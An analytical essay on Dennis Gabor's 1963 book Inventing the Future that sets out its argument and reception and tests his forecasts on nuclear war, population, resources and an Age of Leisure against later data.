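# Dennis Gabor's Inventing the Future (1963): its argument, structure and reception

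## The book and its claim that futures can be invented

In *Inventing the Future* (1963), the Hungarian-British physicist and engineer Dennis Gabor (1900–1979) examines the prospects of industrial civilization. He names three dangers: nuclear war, overpopulation and an "Age of Leisure", in which the work of a small minority keeps everyone else in comfort. He argues that nobody can predict the future but that people can invent futures. His sentence saying this is now far better known than the book.

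When Gabor wrote of inventing the future, he was borrowing a word from his own trade. He came from Budapest, studied engineering there and in Berlin, and worked on lamps for Siemens and Halske until he lost his contract within weeks of Hitler's rise to power. From 1934 he worked in England for the British Thomson-Houston Company, and from 1949 until he retired in 1967 he taught at Imperial College London. In 1947 he invented holography, a way of recording a wave completely enough to rebuild an image of the object from the record, for which he received the Nobel Prize for Physics in 1971. According to the Encyclopedia.com biography *Gabor, Dennis*, his ideas went into more than a hundred patents, and he admitted to living for the compulsion to invent.

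### From lecture to paperback

The book began as Gabor's inaugural lecture at Imperial College, "Electronic Inventions and their Impact on Civilisation", which he delivered on 3 March 1959 after the college gave him a personal chair in 1958. An abridged version appeared in the London monthly *Encounter* in May 1960 as a fourteen-page essay titled *Inventing the Future*. Gabor then expanded its themes into a book, which he wrote in "a year of Saturdays".

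Secker and Warburg published *Inventing the Future* in London in 1963, no later than March, since *New Scientist* reviewed it on the 28th. The American edition, from Knopf, has a 1963 copyright, but one library catalogue dates it 1963 and another 1964. A Penguin paperback followed in 1964. The page numbers differ between editions, so readers tracing a quotation need to know which edition it came from. Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, a survey of a century of writing on leisure, quotes the book at length and cites it only as "Gabor, 1964". He must mean the Knopf edition, because he quotes page 201 and the Penguin stops at 199.

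Gabor opens, on page 3 of the Knopf edition, with a "trilemma" of war, overpopulation and leisure. He says people will "know what to do" if war or overpopulation comes, but will be psychologically unprepared for general leisure. A trilemma is normally a forced choice among three bad options, whereas a civilization could suffer war and overpopulation together. The word makes better sense if leisure is what awaits a civilization that escapes the other two, and Gabor does write in that way. He forecasts the Age of Leisure on the condition that nuclear war does not wipe out civilization first. In "Utopia or Dystopia?", an address to engineers printed in The New Hungarian Quarterly (1967), he lists nuclear weapons and the spectre of overpopulation among the products of science and technology, then adds "as a third alternative" the prospect of universal boredom.

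The page numbers in the Knopf edition show the order of the argument. By page 20 Gabor has introduced his "defence mechanisms", the arms spending, waste and needless work that he thought were delaying the Age of Leisure. Around page 156 he asks what the restless West might learn from the East, and on page 201 he describes "Mozartian man", his ideal person for an age of comfort. The famous sentence about inventing futures comes near the end, on page 207, and the bibliography starts on page 215. In context, the sentence is Gabor's answer to the trilemma. He thinks invention has brought civilization into danger but might also get it out. When the sentence is quoted alone, as in TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it*, it reads as a thought about innovation in general.

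### The thesis in steps

Quote Investigator, a website that traces quotations, checked the passage against both the London edition (pages 184–185) and the Knopf. It is short and compressed. Laid out as an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational thinking, even with the help of any conceivable computer, cannot predict the future. It can only map the "probability space", the range of possible futures as it appears from the present.
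2. The map soon goes out of date, because tomorrow one of the possible states will have become actual and the range will be different.
3. Technological and social inventions widen the range all the time, "for good or for evil".
4. The mental processes behind invention are "rational but not logical", by which Gabor means that they are not deductive.
5. What nobody can deduce from present knowledge, nobody can mark on a map drawn from present knowledge.
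6. Therefore people can bring about futures that no earlier forecast contains.

The fifth step is not in Gabor's text, but something like it is needed to make the remarks about deduction relevant to prediction. The sixth makes explicit what he conveyed only through the slogan, "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented."

In mathematics, a "probability space" is a set of possible outcomes together with the probabilities of the events one can form from them. Gabor uses the term loosely and offers no formulas, but the strict meaning helps to show why he thought invention so awkward for forecasters. A forecaster who learns a new fact B revises the probability of an outcome A by the rule P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If A had probability zero, the numerator is zero for any B, so no evidence can raise it. An outcome that nobody has thought of is not even in the set. Learning from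 events can therefore only shift belief among outcomes already in the set, whereas invention, in Gabor's view, adds new ones.

The passage leaves unclear whether the space consists of what people know or what they are able to do. The phrase "as it appears at the present" suggests knowledge, but when Gabor calls the space incomparably larger than it was before the industrial revolution, he seems to mean ability. The two can differ. Nothing in physics forbade a hologram in 1700, but nobody could have made one or would have thought of it. The case against prediction needs only the limits of knowledge, while the hopeful half of the thesis, which Gabor introduces by declaring that "we are still the masters of our fate", needs an actual increase in human powers. He probably meant both, and since inventions usually increase knowledge and ability together, the ambiguity does little harm to his argument.

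The supplied fifth premise is more vulnerable. People often foresee what an invention will do long before anyone can say how to build it. Gabor himself writes in The New Hungarian Quarterly that the "uncommon man" had dreamt for centuries of seeing at a distance, of horseless carriages and of flying machines. A forecaster in 1800 could have listed all of these as possibilities without deducing any of them. The premise therefore holds for how an invention works but fails, at least sometimes, for its purpose. Gabor can concede this, and perhaps should welcome it, because his practical advice is that people should first imagine a future worth having and then look for the means.

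Gabor's slogan moves from the singular "the future" to the plural "futures", and this change is part of his argument. "The future" is the one course of events that will actually happen, which nobody can predict. "Futures" are possible courses of events, and people can add to them without knowing which one will happen. The early paraphrase "we cannot predict the future, but we can invent it" loses this distinction, because "it" refers to the same single future that we cannot predict.

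### Social invention and the duty of intellectuals

Gabor argues that social inventions, like technological ones, widen the probability space. A social invention is a new institution, rule or custom, and Gabor thought the world was badly short of them. Optica's *Dennis Gabor*, a short biography by the optics society, reports his belief that institutions were seriously out of step with technology and that inventive people should work on social inventions first. It lists *Inventing the Future* as one of three books in which he expressed this view. He held this view for the rest of his working life. In *Banquet speech*, given at the Nobel banquet, Gabor (1971) asked the whole next generation to apply its talents to "wise social institutions" first.

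In his 1967 address, Gabor explains the lag in social invention with a joke about a drunk who loses sixpence in the dark and looks for it under a street lamp because that is where the light is. He thinks engineers similarly move from one difficulty to the next one they might be able to solve, whether or not anybody needs the solution. He does not expect politicians to fill the gap, since they reason from historical parallels and the present situation has none. Nor does he expect much from artists, who in his view have sunk into pessimism. That leaves people whose profession is creating new things, and he tells his audience that they cannot shake off the responsibility. He then repeats the sentence about inventing futures, word for word, as the essence of what he has to say.

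Robert Jungk, who directed the group Mankind 2000 International in Vienna, offered another explanation. In *The Need for Social Invention* (1967), he observed that there had been little social invention and found the reasons understandable. The social inventions of totalitarian governments had turned into nightmares, society had proved more complex than reformers supposed, and intellectuals preferred analysing facts to creating concepts, in a culture that ridiculed visionaries. He urged his fellow intellectuals not to commit what Gabor had called the "second trahison des clercs" by refusing the call to have useful visions of the future. The phrase alludes to Julien Benda's *La Trahison des clercs* (1927), which accused intellectuals of deserting truth and justice for political passions.

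The phrase sums up Gabor's position well, but there is too little evidence to attribute it to *Inventing the Future*. Jungk, speaking four years after the book came out, credits Gabor without naming a book, lecture or article. The remark that there has been little social invention is Jungk's own. The passage Veal quotes from page 20 of the Knopf edition is milder: the intellectuals "are aloof or take refuge in the problems of backward countries".

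Two difficulties with this half of the thesis came up in the same discussion. Jungk had once believed that imagination could break free of the present, but he had begun to doubt it, since even Einstein's creativity owed much to the thinking of its time. If he is right, the futures that people invent will be closer to existing ideas than Gabor's talk of non-deductive leaps suggests. Jungk also conceded that an intellectual elite might impose its own image of the future on everybody else. This worry applies more to Gabor than to Jungk. The claim that futures can be invented does not specify who should invent them, but Gabor's answer was consistently the highly gifted. He promoted what *Gabor, Dennis* records as "a force of thinkers", who were to supply visions thirty or forty years ahead, and in 1968 he became a founding member of the Club of Rome, a select group concerned with global problems.

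### Norman's objection

Don Norman, who writes on design and technology, thinks the slogan is false. In *You can’t predict the future by inventing it*, he argues that the most successful inventions transform the world in ways nobody can foresee when they are made. He proposes his own law instead, that inventions can change the future but "their long-term impact cannot be predicted".

This objection misreads Gabor, who never presented invention as a method of prediction and would have agreed with the first half of Norman's law. It does apply to the later slogan that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. But part of the objection still applies to Gabor. A future, in his sense, is a condition of society, while an inventor makes a device or an institution. If nobody can tell what condition of society a device will lead to after thirty years, it is doubtful that its inventor has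 invented a future.

Gabor's own great invention, holography, can illustrate this, though Norman does not use it as an example. In 1947 Gabor wanted to see atoms, but defects in the lenses of electron microscopes prevented this. While sitting on a bench at a tennis club, he thought of recording the distorted electron picture and correcting it afterwards with light. By the end of the year he had made hazy images of printed words, using a mercury lamp in place of electrons. Associated Electrical Industries worked on the intended application, a holographic electron microscope, from 1950, but found no real advantage over ordinary instruments and closed the project in 1955. Gabor told one of its researchers that he had let out "a very ill wind". People he had not been working with revived the idea. Emmett Leith came across it while doing classified radar research at the University of Michigan,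 and in 1962 he and Juris Upatnieks made the first holograms with a laser, a device that nobody had demonstrated before 1960. Imperial College London's *The Dennis Gabor Lecture* explains that conventional lamps gave light that was too weak or too diffuse for commercial holography.

So far the case favours Norman, but less completely than the short version suggests. *Gabor, Dennis* calls the usual story about the laser "only partly true", because interest in holography was already rising and some advances of the period did not use lasers, though the dramatic three-dimensional images did require them. Gabor had also suggested in a 1949 paper that a single interference photograph could record a three-dimensional object, so he foresaw the application that made holography famous. He did not foresee that it would succeed while the microscope failed, or that he would have to wait more than a decade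 for other people's work to make it possible.

Gabor could reply to Norman that people can make futures without fully controlling them. The passage supports this modest reading, since it says that inventions have widened the range of possibilities for evil as well as for good. But on this reading "masters of our fate" is an exaggeration, because those who create a possibility do not decide who will use it.

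I think a better reply on Gabor's behalf can be found in his 1967 address. There Gabor praises cybernetics, the science of control by feedback, and gives its main teaching as "see what you are doing!" A helmsman does not need to predict the whole voyage if he can watch the ship and correct its course. In the same way, a society could introduce an institution without knowing its effects thirty years on, if it keeps watching and is willing to change its mind. This answers Norman's point for any invention whose bad effects appear gradually and leave time for repair. It is no use against a nuclear war, which Gabor thought could destroy civilization in a day.

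### The forecasts

Gabor argues that nobody can predict the future, yet he makes forecasts of his own. He states on pages 6–7 of the Knopf edition that, unless nuclear war wipes out civilization, the Age of Leisure "will be a reality within one generation" in the West and the USSR. The condition makes this forecast easier to reconcile with his thesis, and it could also be read as a description of where present trends lead. But "will be" is too definite for one possibility among an infinity of them. The forecast also dates the long-run social effect of a set of inventions, which on Gabor's account of invention ought to be among the hardest things to know.

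Some of his other statements about the future raise no such problem. In The New Hungarian Quarterly he points out that exponential curves rise to infinity only in mathematics, and that in the physical world they either level off or drop catastrophically. This rules out some futures without predicting which of the others will occur. His later enthusiasm for computer models is also more consistent with his 1963 position than it may seem. The Spectator (1972) mocked him for falling "hook, line and sinker" for the models that the Club of Rome had publicized, and objected that a model is no better than its starting assumptions. Gabor had already said as much in 1963, when he confined computers to mapping the possibilities visible at the time. He could therefore recommend such models for mapping possible futures, though not for predicting which would occur.

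Gabor admits in the book that anything written about the future will reveal more about its author than about what is to come. He later became more careful about dates. By 1967 automation had still not produced mass leisure, which Gabor attributed in large part to Parkinson's Law, the rule that work expands to fill the time available. He said he "would not dare to set a limit" to how long this could go on.

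## Nuclear war and overpopulation

When Gabor remarks that people would "know what to do" in a nuclear war or an overcrowded world, his point is that wars and shortages are as old as history, and people have habits for dealing with them, such as obeying orders, sharing what there is and rebuilding afterwards. He cannot mean that they would survive, since he thinks a nuclear war could wipe out civilization. Leisure for everyone, by contrast, is "a complete novelty in human history", a phrase Veal quotes from the Knopf edition. The contrast is more convincing for overpopulation than for war, because a war that destroyed the cities of two continents in a day would also be new, and it is hard to see how earlier wars would have prepared anybody for it.

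Gabor also thought that war and overpopulation already had remedies in deterrence and birth control. Joel N. Franklin, a professor of applied science at Caltech, described both arguments in a 1966 review of the book for the institute's magazine. According to Franklin, Gabor was writing about the fifty years ahead. Those years have passed, so most of the forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

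### Why Gabor expected no all-out war

Franklin reports Gabor's unqualified forecast that there will be no all-out war. The certainty of retaliation prevents the United States and Russia from attacking each other. Both are prosperous and are losing interest in conflicts between political philosophies.

These reasons can be combined in an inequality that describes deterrence. Suppose a government expects to gain G from a surprise attack, would lose L if the victim struck back, and puts the probability of retaliation at q. The attack is irrational whenever qL exceeds G. Certain retaliation brings q close to 1. Prosperity raises L, because a rich country has more to lose. Indifference to ideology lowers G, because a victory for communism or capitalism is no longer worth much to the victor.

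Malinda Berry (1965), who reviewed the book for the magazine of the student newspaper *The Michigan Daily*, found this part too easy. She says Gabor relies on figures for second strikes, meaning retaliation by weapons that survive a first attack, and for "overkill", the capacity to destroy an enemy many times over. She points out that Bertrand Russell and Walter Millis had used the same data to predict a far darker future. She has a point about overkill. A larger arsenal increases L, but L was already enormous, and the inequality covers only deliberate attacks by governments that weigh the consequences, not a false alarm or a commander who acts without orders.

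Gabor puts nuclear war first among his dangers, although he argues that it will not happen. The ranking makes sense because the seriousness of a danger depends on how much harm it would do as well as how likely it is, and no other item on his list could end civilization in a day. Nuclear war is also unlikely only as long as deterrence holds, so somebody has to maintain deterrence.

Gabor later went further than this defence allows. In an interview printed in Oltmans (1974), *Die Grenzen des Wachstums. Pro und Contra*, he recalled putting the probability of a nuclear war between America and Russia in the twentieth century at zero, and said he had since become even more confident. If the probability were zero, there would be no reason to list the danger. He presumably meant "negligible", but even that is a strong claim about several decades of international politics.

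The two countries have not fought a nuclear war, so the forecast has held. This is strong evidence against the view that war was imminent, but it gives little reason to prefer Gabor's confidence to moderate worry. If the risk had been 1% in every year since 1963, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next 63 years would have been 0.99 to the power of 63, or about 53%. Someone who at first thought no risk and a 1% annual risk equally likely should therefore now favour "no risk" by less than two to one.

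His point about ideology has fared worse, although in one sense it came true more fully than he could have hoped. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, communism ceased to be a cause for which Moscow might fight, but the nuclear rivalry has evidently continued without it. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that Russia and the United States still own almost 86% of the world's nuclear warheads, and both are replacing nearly every part of their arsenals. Their last treaty limiting strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

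### Franklin's submarine

Franklin admired the book; his only serious criticism was that Gabor was complacent about nuclear war. Deterrence as Gabor describes it works between two countries. Once more than two have nuclear missiles, a country that is attacked may not know whom to punish. Franklin imagines a nuclear submarine "of unknown origin" leaving a bomb on New York City, and asks which country the United States would retaliate against.

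The objection concerns q, the probability of retaliation, which overkill does not increase. When only two countries have the weapons, the victim can identify the attacker by elimination. When nine have them, there are eight suspects, and a government that expects to stay hidden among them has little reason to fear the size of its victim's arsenal. The objection can be taken further than Franklin takes it. A third country might attack because it is certain of retaliation, expecting two others to blame and destroy each other. Strategists call this a catalytic war.

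Gabor could reply that his forecast concerns an all-out war between the superpowers. Franklin describes a single bomb set off in New York by an unknown attacker, so the two men could both be right.

Gabor could also argue that deterrence does not require certain retaliation. If the loss from retaliation is a hundred times the gain from attacking, a chance of discovery just over 1% would make the attack irrational. The overkill figures do support this argument, because they imply that the loss would be very large. The attacker might also be identified, since few countries have submarines that could reach New York and the attack might leave traces. But this argument gives up the certainty of retaliation on which he based his case, and it assumes that the victim would be willing to destroy a country on imperfect evidence.

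Gabor's proposals for poor countries suggest a longer-term answer. He expected these countries to become politically steadier as they grew richer, and in a world of prosperous, steady states few governments would want to send the submarine. This would take generations at best, and it would not stop a government that is prosperous but reckless.

Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons when the book came out in 1963. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and Berry noted the following summer that Gabor had written before the test. Gabor later told Oltmans that he had once been less sure of China than of the superpowers, but that it would not try to wipe out the rest of the world as long as Mao's teachings remained its standard. This guarantee is much weaker than the one he had offered for America and Russia, because it depends on the doctrine of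 one man, who died in 1976.

Kristensen and Korda now count nine nuclear-armed states, the five already named plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In January 2026 these states had an estimated 12,187 warheads, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. China's arsenal had grown from about 600 to about 620 warheads in a year.

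Two developments since Gabor's time make Franklin's question harder to answer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that submarine-based nuclear weapons have been spreading, especially among the four nuclear-armed states of the Indo-Pacific. It also warns about missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Franklin worried that a victim would not know who had attacked, but a government that sees one of these missiles coming may know who fired it and still be unable to tell whether the warhead is nuclear.

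No country has yet suffered the anonymous nuclear attack that Franklin imagined in 1966. But he was right that Gabor's argument assumed only two nuclear powers, and that assumption was already becoming outdated when the book went to press.

### Overpopulation and birth control

Franklin reports Gabor's view that the recent population growth came from a fall in the death rate, with no rise in the birth rate. Since nobody would want to raise the death rate again, the only way to slow growth, leaving migration aside, is to lower the birth rate. Gabor concluded that growth "must and will be slowed", and that the world's religions would relax their opposition to birth control as the problem grew more serious.

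The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion is ambiguous. If "birth control" means any reduction in births, it is the only answer by definition. If it means contraception, or a government policy, Gabor needs to show that births would not fall for other reasons, such as later marriage or better schooling for girls.

According to Berry, Gabor proposed that the state permit most families two children, and three or more where both parents could prove high qualifications in "talents, health, beauty, and heredity". This is eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Gabor admitted that the scheme would be difficult to introduce, but thought it possible if people kept it away from "the plane of moral passions" and treated it as an economic question. But a state could hardly grade its citizens' heredity and beauty without raising a moral question.

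The scheme would also have shrunk the population over time, not just stopped its growth. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size in the long run. If most families can have at most two children, and some people have one or none, the average falls below 2.1 unless the state grants a great many exemptions.

Gabor's forecast that population growth would slow has proved accurate. According to Our World in Data, world population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, the year the book came out. At that rate a population doubles in about thirty years. The rate is now 0.9%, at which doubling takes about 77 years, although the world still adds 69 million people a year. Fertility has more than halved, from about 5.3 children per woman in 1963, according to Mal James (2026) in the online magazine *Space Daily*, to 2.3 in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024),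 which reports fertility below 2.1 in more than half of all countries.

The United Nations expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. It attributes 79% of the increase up to 2054 to the momentum of past growth, which has left the world with so many young people that births will exceed deaths for decades even where couples have small families. Even a society that knows what to do about overpopulation therefore cannot get quick results, and it would act too late if it waited until crowding became unbearable.

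A newer estimate puts the end of population growth much earlier, in 2056. It comes from a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, which Aris (2026) reports on in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same paper, gives the peak population as 9 billion. The economists found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting levelling-off in any of them. They estimate that world fertility in 2026 may be 2.2 or lower. That would probably be below the replacement level, which for the whole world is slightly above the 2.1 that applies where few people die young.

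Gabor was less successful in predicting how the change would happen. China limited family size by law for decades, but fertility also fell in countries without such laws, and no country needed to test parents for beauty. He was at most half right about religion. In 1968, five years after the book, Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Catholic Church's ban on artificial contraception. Yet 红星新闻 quotes Fernández-Villaverde as saying that births have declined among people of different religious backgrounds, in both conservative and liberal societies. Many believers seem to have changed their practice without waiting for doctrine to change. In this respect people knew what to do and needed less direction than Gabor supposed.

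### Raw materials and poor countries

Franklin also reports that Gabor expected serious shortages of lead, zinc, copper, tin, petroleum and other natural resources within fifty years. Gabor called this the least of our worries because it was a challenge to technology, and mankind handles technological problems more readily than any others.

The fifty years ended in 2013, and the world had not run out of any of the five. This does not quite refute Gabor, because he expected new inventions to solve the shortage. In a sentence that Berry quotes, he forecasts that it "cannot be solved by present-day technology", meaning the technology of the early 1960s. If better methods of finding and extracting ores and oil prevented the shortage, events went as he hoped.

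The same condition makes the forecast difficult to test. Official figures usually measure reserves, the quantity that producers have located and could extract profitably with existing methods at existing prices. Reserves grow when methods improve or prices rise, so even complete reserve figures for 2013 would not show how scarce copper would have been with the mining methods of 1963. Franklin's summary also does not define "serious". A metal can become expensive enough that some users switch to substitutes long before it runs out.

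Gabor's later remarks contain a better objection to his optimism. In *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, a review of Gabor's *The Mature Society*, Maddox (1972) reports that Gabor still treated the exhaustion of raw materials as a remote threat that should not mesmerize anyone. But Gabor complained to Oltmans of an appalling waste of resources. He said that people use copper and tin without a thought for future scarcity as long as they are cheap, and that they were burning in about a century oil that had taken hundreds of millions of years to accumulate. He wanted nuclear energy to replace oil and coal, and synthetic oil to replace natural oil, while the wells were still flowing. He hoped to mobilize scientists and engineers to develop the necessary inventions, which were not yet profitable but would one day be indispensable. If he was right, technology does not meet such problems as readily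 as his optimism implied, because low prices give companies little reason to develop substitutes early, and somebody else has to pay for them.

The other problem is the poverty and "political immaturity" of the less developed countries, which Gabor took more seriously because he thought they responded most slowly to scientific progress. He proposed that the United States and the other most advanced countries spend 2% of their income on improving the technology of the rest of the world. He argued that poor countries would become politically more mature and less volatile as they became economically self-sufficient.

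Rich countries as a group have never come near that figure. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts the aid of the main donor countries at $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their combined national income. Giving 2% would have meant about $1.3 trillion, nearly eight times as much. Norway, the most generous donor by this measure, gave 1.03%. Only Denmark, Luxembourg and Sweden also exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%, which is about a third of what Gabor wanted. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and the OECD projects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026.

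The comparison is rough. Official aid includes emergency relief and the cost of housing refugees inside the donor countries. Refugee housing alone took 13.2% of the total in 2025, so the share that goes into technology must be well below 0.26%. But the aid figures leave out the technology that poor countries acquire through trade and private investment. Several countries that were poor in 1963 have since industrialized with much less help than Gabor thought necessary. It is more doubtful that wealth makes a country less dangerous. China is far richer than it was when Gabor wrote, and it is greatly expanding its nuclear forces.

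## The Age of Leisure and how Gabor proposed to meet it

Gabor had definite remedies for overpopulation and for poverty, but nothing so definite to offer for the Age of Leisure. Veal quotes most of the argument with page numbers from the Knopf edition, and Franklin supplies the premise about people's need for work. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Automation will let a small minority keep everyone else "in idle luxury" (pages 4–5).
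2. Unless nuclear war wipes out civilization, this will happen within one generation in the Western countries and the USSR (pages 6–7).
3. The United States would have reached this state already, but arms spending, waste and unproductive working hours are delaying it (pages 6–7 and 18).
4. These defence mechanisms are powerful but unstable, and technology keeps advancing all the time (page 20).
5. People must have work to be mentally healthy, and the work must seem meaningful and important.
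6. Leisure for everyone is new in history, so people are psychologically unprepared to live without such work (pages 4–5).

Gabor concludes that society must change its values. If the defences really are unstable, it had better do so soon.

In the opening pages, Gabor quotes an earlier statement of the idea, John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". *A dream of ease* (Granter, 2008), a history of forecasts about work, reproduces the central passage. Keynes thought that mankind might solve the economic problem within a hundred years and would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom from economic cares. He thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might postpone the difficulty for a long time.

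Gabor brought Keynes's date forward from about 2030 to the early 1990s, if a generation is thirty years. He also expected a minority to do the remaining work, whereas Keynes had shared it out. This makes the psychological problem much worse, because someone with a fifteen-hour week still has a trade, colleagues and a workplace. It also raises the question of how the majority would get an income, since machines can produce enough for everybody without everybody being able to pay for it. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution urged President Johnson to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. Gabor's majority could not live in "idle luxury" without some arrangement of this kind.

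Gabor anticipates the objection that some peoples have always lived at leisure. He describes Samoa, Burma and Bali as small earthly paradises where people worked little and were satisfied with what they had, but calls the technological paradise "an entirely different matter". He seems to mean that these peoples were content because they wanted little, whereas industrial society offers luxury to people whose habits all come from work. The examples are doubtful, since irrigated rice, the staple of both Burma and Bali, takes a lot of labour to grow. If they are sound, they suggest that people can bear leisure if they grow up with customs to fill it. That would make Gabor's diagnosis less alarming and give him some reason to hope that a change of values would work.

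### From productivity to leisure

As an illustration, if output per hour grows by 3% a year for thirty years, an hour's work then yields 1.03 to the power of 30, or about 2.427, times as much as before. The output of a 2,000-hour year then takes 2,000 / 2.427, or about 824 hours, which is just under sixteen hours a week and very close to Keynes's figure. The 3% rate was realistic at the time. *Statues of Daedalus* (Harrington, 1965) puts American growth at 3.1% a year between 1958 and 1963.

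But people need not take the gain as free time. They could go on working 2,000 hours and have 143% more goods, or work 1,000 hours and have 21% more. Productivity growth therefore produces leisure only if people decide, or find, that they have enough. Gabor later asserted, in *The Mature Society* (1972), that advanced societies such as the United States were close to saturation in economic goods, which Maddox thought "probably quite wrong".

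The illustration also leaves more people in work than Gabor's small minority. If full-time workers did all the remaining work, 41 of every 100 would still have a job. Reducing that number to ten would take about 78 years at 3% growth, or thirty years if productivity grew by about 8% a year. Gabor can rely on slower growth only because he thinks much existing work is already needless. If half of it were needless, 3% growth would leave about 21 workers in every 100 after thirty years. So he needs the defence mechanisms both to explain why leisure had not arrived by 1963 and to make his date plausible.

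### The forecast and the working year

A generation from 1963 ends in about 1993. The average American worker worked 1,990 hours in 1950 and 1,928 in 1958, according to *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for United States*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. OECD figures reprinted by JILPT, a Japanese labour institute, in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) put the US average at 1,878 hours in 1990 and 1,886 in 1995. Different organisations compiled the two series, so small differences between them mean little, but a change on the scale Gabor expected would be visible in either.

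| Country | Hours per worker, 1990 | Hours per worker, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,878 | 1,796 | −4% |
| United Kingdom | 1,617 | 1,512 | −6% |
| Italy | 1,864 | 1,709 | −8% |
| France | 1,645 | 1,491 | −9% |
| Germany | 1,573 | 1,331 | −15% |

JILPT warns that these figures are suitable for comparisons over time within a country but not for ranking countries. The figures include part-time workers, so part of the decline may come from growth in part-time jobs. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without reaching the Age of Leisure. Voronoi's *Visualizing Annual Working Hours in OECD Countries*, a chart compiled from other people's data, lists 1,874 hours a year for Russia, more than for the United States.

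Working hours are only an indirect test, because Gabor defined the Age of Leisure by how few people would need to work. By that measure, the opposite has happened. The employment rate in OECD countries averaged 72.1% in the first quarter of 2026, which OECD (2026) describes as historically high. Total employment reached 670 million in May, about 26% more than in 2001, and unemployment was 4.9%, according to OECD (2026) figures published with the same *Employment Outlook*.

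In *Of Time, Work and Leisure* (1962), published a year before Gabor's book, the political scientist Sebastian de Grazia warned that wise men had predicted more free time every half century since the industrial revolution, and "up to now they have all been wrong". The machine had inspired all of them, and he thought its future much easier to foretell than that of free time. After analysing working hours from 1850 to 1960, he concluded that the celebrated gains in free time were "largely myth".

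De Grazia was right about Gabor's forecast but overstated the historical case. Our World in Data finds that working hours have fallen substantially over the past 150 years, most of all in today's richest countries. In Germany the working year shrank by nearly 60% between 1870 and 2017, according to Ortiz-Ospina and Giattino (2021). These figures do not refute him completely, because commuting and housework take up some of the hours away from a job, and de Grazia complained that people with time-saving appliances looked harried. Still, a fall of that size is hard to dismiss as a myth. But it was slow. At the average German rate, hours drop by about 17% in thirty years, so the long trend gave no reason to expect an Age of Leisure by 1993.

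Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a more careful attempt in *The Year 2000* (1967). They noticed that Americans had taken very little of the postwar rise in productivity as leisure. From about 2,000 hours a year for people who worked more or less full-time, they extrapolated the trend to between 1,700 and 1,900 hours in 2000. They also speculated that the taste for leisure might revive and bring the figure below 1,500, possibly below 1,000. One of their scenarios, for a "leisure-oriented" society, had 1,100 working hours a year, with 147 working days and 218 days off.

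The actual American figure for 2000 was 1,880 hours, near the top of the extrapolated range, and it would be higher without part-time workers. The extrapolation was about right, while the projection that assumed a revived taste for leisure was badly wrong. Veal points out that Kahn and Wiener gave no basis for that assumption. But they offered several possible futures, including the cautious one, and so followed Gabor's own idea of mapping possibilities more closely than he did with his unqualified "will be."

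Veal suggests that slower growth may explain why the shorter working year never came. Kahn and Wiener seem to have assumed 3% a year, whereas American productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year between 1970 and 2000. This can be only part of the explanation, because thirty years at 1.5% would still have allowed Americans to produce the output of a 2,000-hour year in about 1,280 hours. Another part may be that many workers never received the gain. Veal cites a finding that real wages and salaries in the United States were static between 1973 and 1990, and an employee whose pay is not rising can work less only by giving up goods.

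### Who or what kept people at work

Gabor's forecast of an age of leisure failed, but he had already offered an explanation. On page 18 he borrows the psychoanalytic term "defence mechanism", an unconscious way of keeping anxiety at bay. He thinks "the social organism" uses arms, waste and Parkinson's Law in this way to stave off the danger of leisure. Two pages later he lets readers take this as metaphor or as fact. Either way, he thinks, civilization acts as though it can see leisure coming and does "not like the look of it".

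This is a witty metaphor, but it explains nothing. For it to be literally true, unease about free time would have to lead to larger arms budgets. Gabor's quoted remarks do not describe how that would happen, and Soviet missiles were reason enough for the United States to build its own.

It is also hard to say what evidence would count against Gabor's forecast, because if leisure does not arrive, that can be explained by saying the defences against it were stronger than he supposed. By 1967 he would set no limit to how long Parkinson's Law could go on, so the forecast no longer had a date by which it could fail.

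The parts of this idea can be tested separately. American military spending fell from roughly 9% of national output in the early 1960s to about 3% at the end of the century. If arms had been holding leisure back, some of the labour released should have turned into free time, but hours per worker hardly changed. Gabor could reply that waste took the place of arms, but he would then need a measure of waste that does not simply count whatever work people are still doing. Parkinson's Law could be tested in a single office. If the staff work four days a week instead of five and output falls by a fifth, they were not stretching their work to fill the time.

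Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher admired by the New Left of the 1960s, thought that the resistance to leisure came from capitalism. According to Granter, Marcuse believed that capitalist society creates "false needs", which keep workers permanently dissatisfied and so willing to go on toiling. Marcuse thought automation could already have cut working time enormously, but people with time to think might have questioned the system, so advanced industrial society was "in permanent mobilization against this possibility". Granter also describes research by the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, who found that American business leaders between the wars worried that workers with enough goods would choose shorter hours, and promoted a "gospel of consumption" to prevent it. Hunnicutt's research supplies Marcuse's account with identifiable people who had a motive and a method for resisting leisure, which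 Gabor's account lacks.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith reached a similar conclusion without Marcuse's politics. In *The New Industrial State* (1967) he observed that over thirty years the average working week in American industry had stayed almost constant while real weekly earnings had nearly doubled. He blamed advertising, new products and built-in obsolescence, and thought that without them many people would prefer more leisure.

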